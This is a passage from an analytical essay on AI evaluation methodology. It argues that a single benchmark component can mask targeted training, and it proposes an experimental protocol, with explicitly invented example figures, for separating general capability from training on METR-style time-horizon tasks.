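### When a common factor is a common training target

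Component analysis looks for patterns across benchmarks without assuming a single ability. It finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. Even when the first component explains nearly all the variation, it isn't necessarily general capability.

One component can explain all the variation in benchmark scores even when most of the improvement comes from targeted training. Suppose developers train for nine of ten benchmarks. Each year, general capability adds 2 points to every score, and targeted training adds 6 more to each of the nine. The trained scores rise by 8 points a year and the untrained score by 2. Because all ten rise in straight lines, they correlate perfectly, and one component explains 100% of the variation. Yet three-quarters of the gain on the nine trained benchmarks comes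 from targeted training.

The analysis fails to separate general capability from targeted training because the two rise together. It could separate them if some developers trained for different benchmarks, because models of the same age would then have different score profiles and a second component would appear. When all the leading developers buy similar coding and mathematics environments, their models show little of this variation.

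The same caution applies to MCI, whose modelling method Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix to METR's November update. Agreement between MCI and the time horizon would be informative only to the extent that MCI includes work developers don't train on. An index also can't show by itself how large a speed-up is, because Lewis's objection to measuring capability in hours applies to benchmark scores too.

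### A protocol for testing one trend

A convincing test would combine these methods on two families of tasks. Family A would be coding tasks like those developers train on. Family B would be tasks that the developer confirms it hasn't used in training, such as diagnosing faults in an invented machine from its manual and logs. A program would check the answers in both families, so that differences in grading aren't mistaken for differences in ability.

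The researchers would need at least three models, two from before the suspected training expanded and one from after. They would also need to time people from the same pool on both task families. Most tasks should be longer than 30 minutes, because length barely affects difficulty for shorter ones. If each family had 100 tasks averaging two hours, and three people attempted each task, the timing would take 1,200 hours. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, that would cost $60,000 to $120,000 before bonuses.

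The comparisons would then go in this order:

1. Test the newest model on old and freshly written tasks from family A. A much lower score on the fresh tasks would point to contamination, which has to be ruled out before the other results mean much.
2. Compare growth on A and B between the two earlier models. This shows whether the families already behaved differently.
3. Compare growth on A and B between the second model and the newest one.
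4. Give the second model and the newest one the same training on family A, and measure the gap between them again.

| Comparison | If composition dominates | If targeted training dominates | If general capability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on A and B, earlier models | Already different | Similar | Similar |
| Growth on A and B, newest model | Different by about the same ratio as before | Much faster on A | Similar |
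| Gap on A after equal preparation | Mostly remains | Mostly closes | Mostly remains |

The earlier models matter because an extra hour of human time may add more difficulty in one task family than in the other. If horizons on A had always doubled three times as often as horizons on B, the newest model's faster growth on A would be evidence about the tasks rather than its training.

The following figures are invented. The three models came out a year apart.

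| | First model | Second model | Newest model | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A (trained) | 30 min | 1 hour | 8 hours | Eightfold (3 doublings) |
| Family B (untrained) | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | Twofold (1 doubling) |

The time horizon doubled on both families in the first year, so they were well matched. In the second year, the doubling time was four months on A and 12 months on B. This suggests that one of the three doublings on A came from general capability and the other two from targeted training. The doubling on B may have carried over from training on A, but it still counts as general capability because it appeared on work the model wasn't trained for.

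The example also shows how targeted training can make the measured trend depend on the mix of tasks. If a suite drew half its tasks from each family, the newest model's horizon would be about four hours and the doubling time six months. If it drew three-quarters of them from A, the horizon would be about 5.7 hours and the doubling time 4.8 months. The mix would have made no difference a year earlier, when the horizons on A and B were equal.

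Giving both models the same training on A would then test whether practice explains the newest model's larger lead there. If the training raised the second model's horizon from one hour to four and left the newest model's at eight, the remaining gap would be one doubling, the same as on B, so practice would explain the other two. If the second model reached only 80 minutes, the gap would still be 2.6 doublings. In that case, either the researchers used much less training than the developer had, or something other than practice made the newest model better at A.

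If the horizons were as uncertain as METR's, even this difference of two doublings would be only just distinguishable from noise. Each horizon would have a standard error of about half a doubling, and the comparison uses four horizons, so the difference would have a standard error of about one doubling. Concentrating the tasks near the models' horizons would reduce this error, as would using the same tasks for every model.

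Nobody appears to have published such a test on METR's tasks. Most of the tasks are private, developers keep their training data confidential, and only they can retrain their leading models. An outside evaluator can get access to information about training, as METR did at Anthropic, but little of it may reach the public. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. University researchers could run a smaller version of the test without help from METR or Anthropic, using open-weight models and two new families of tasks.
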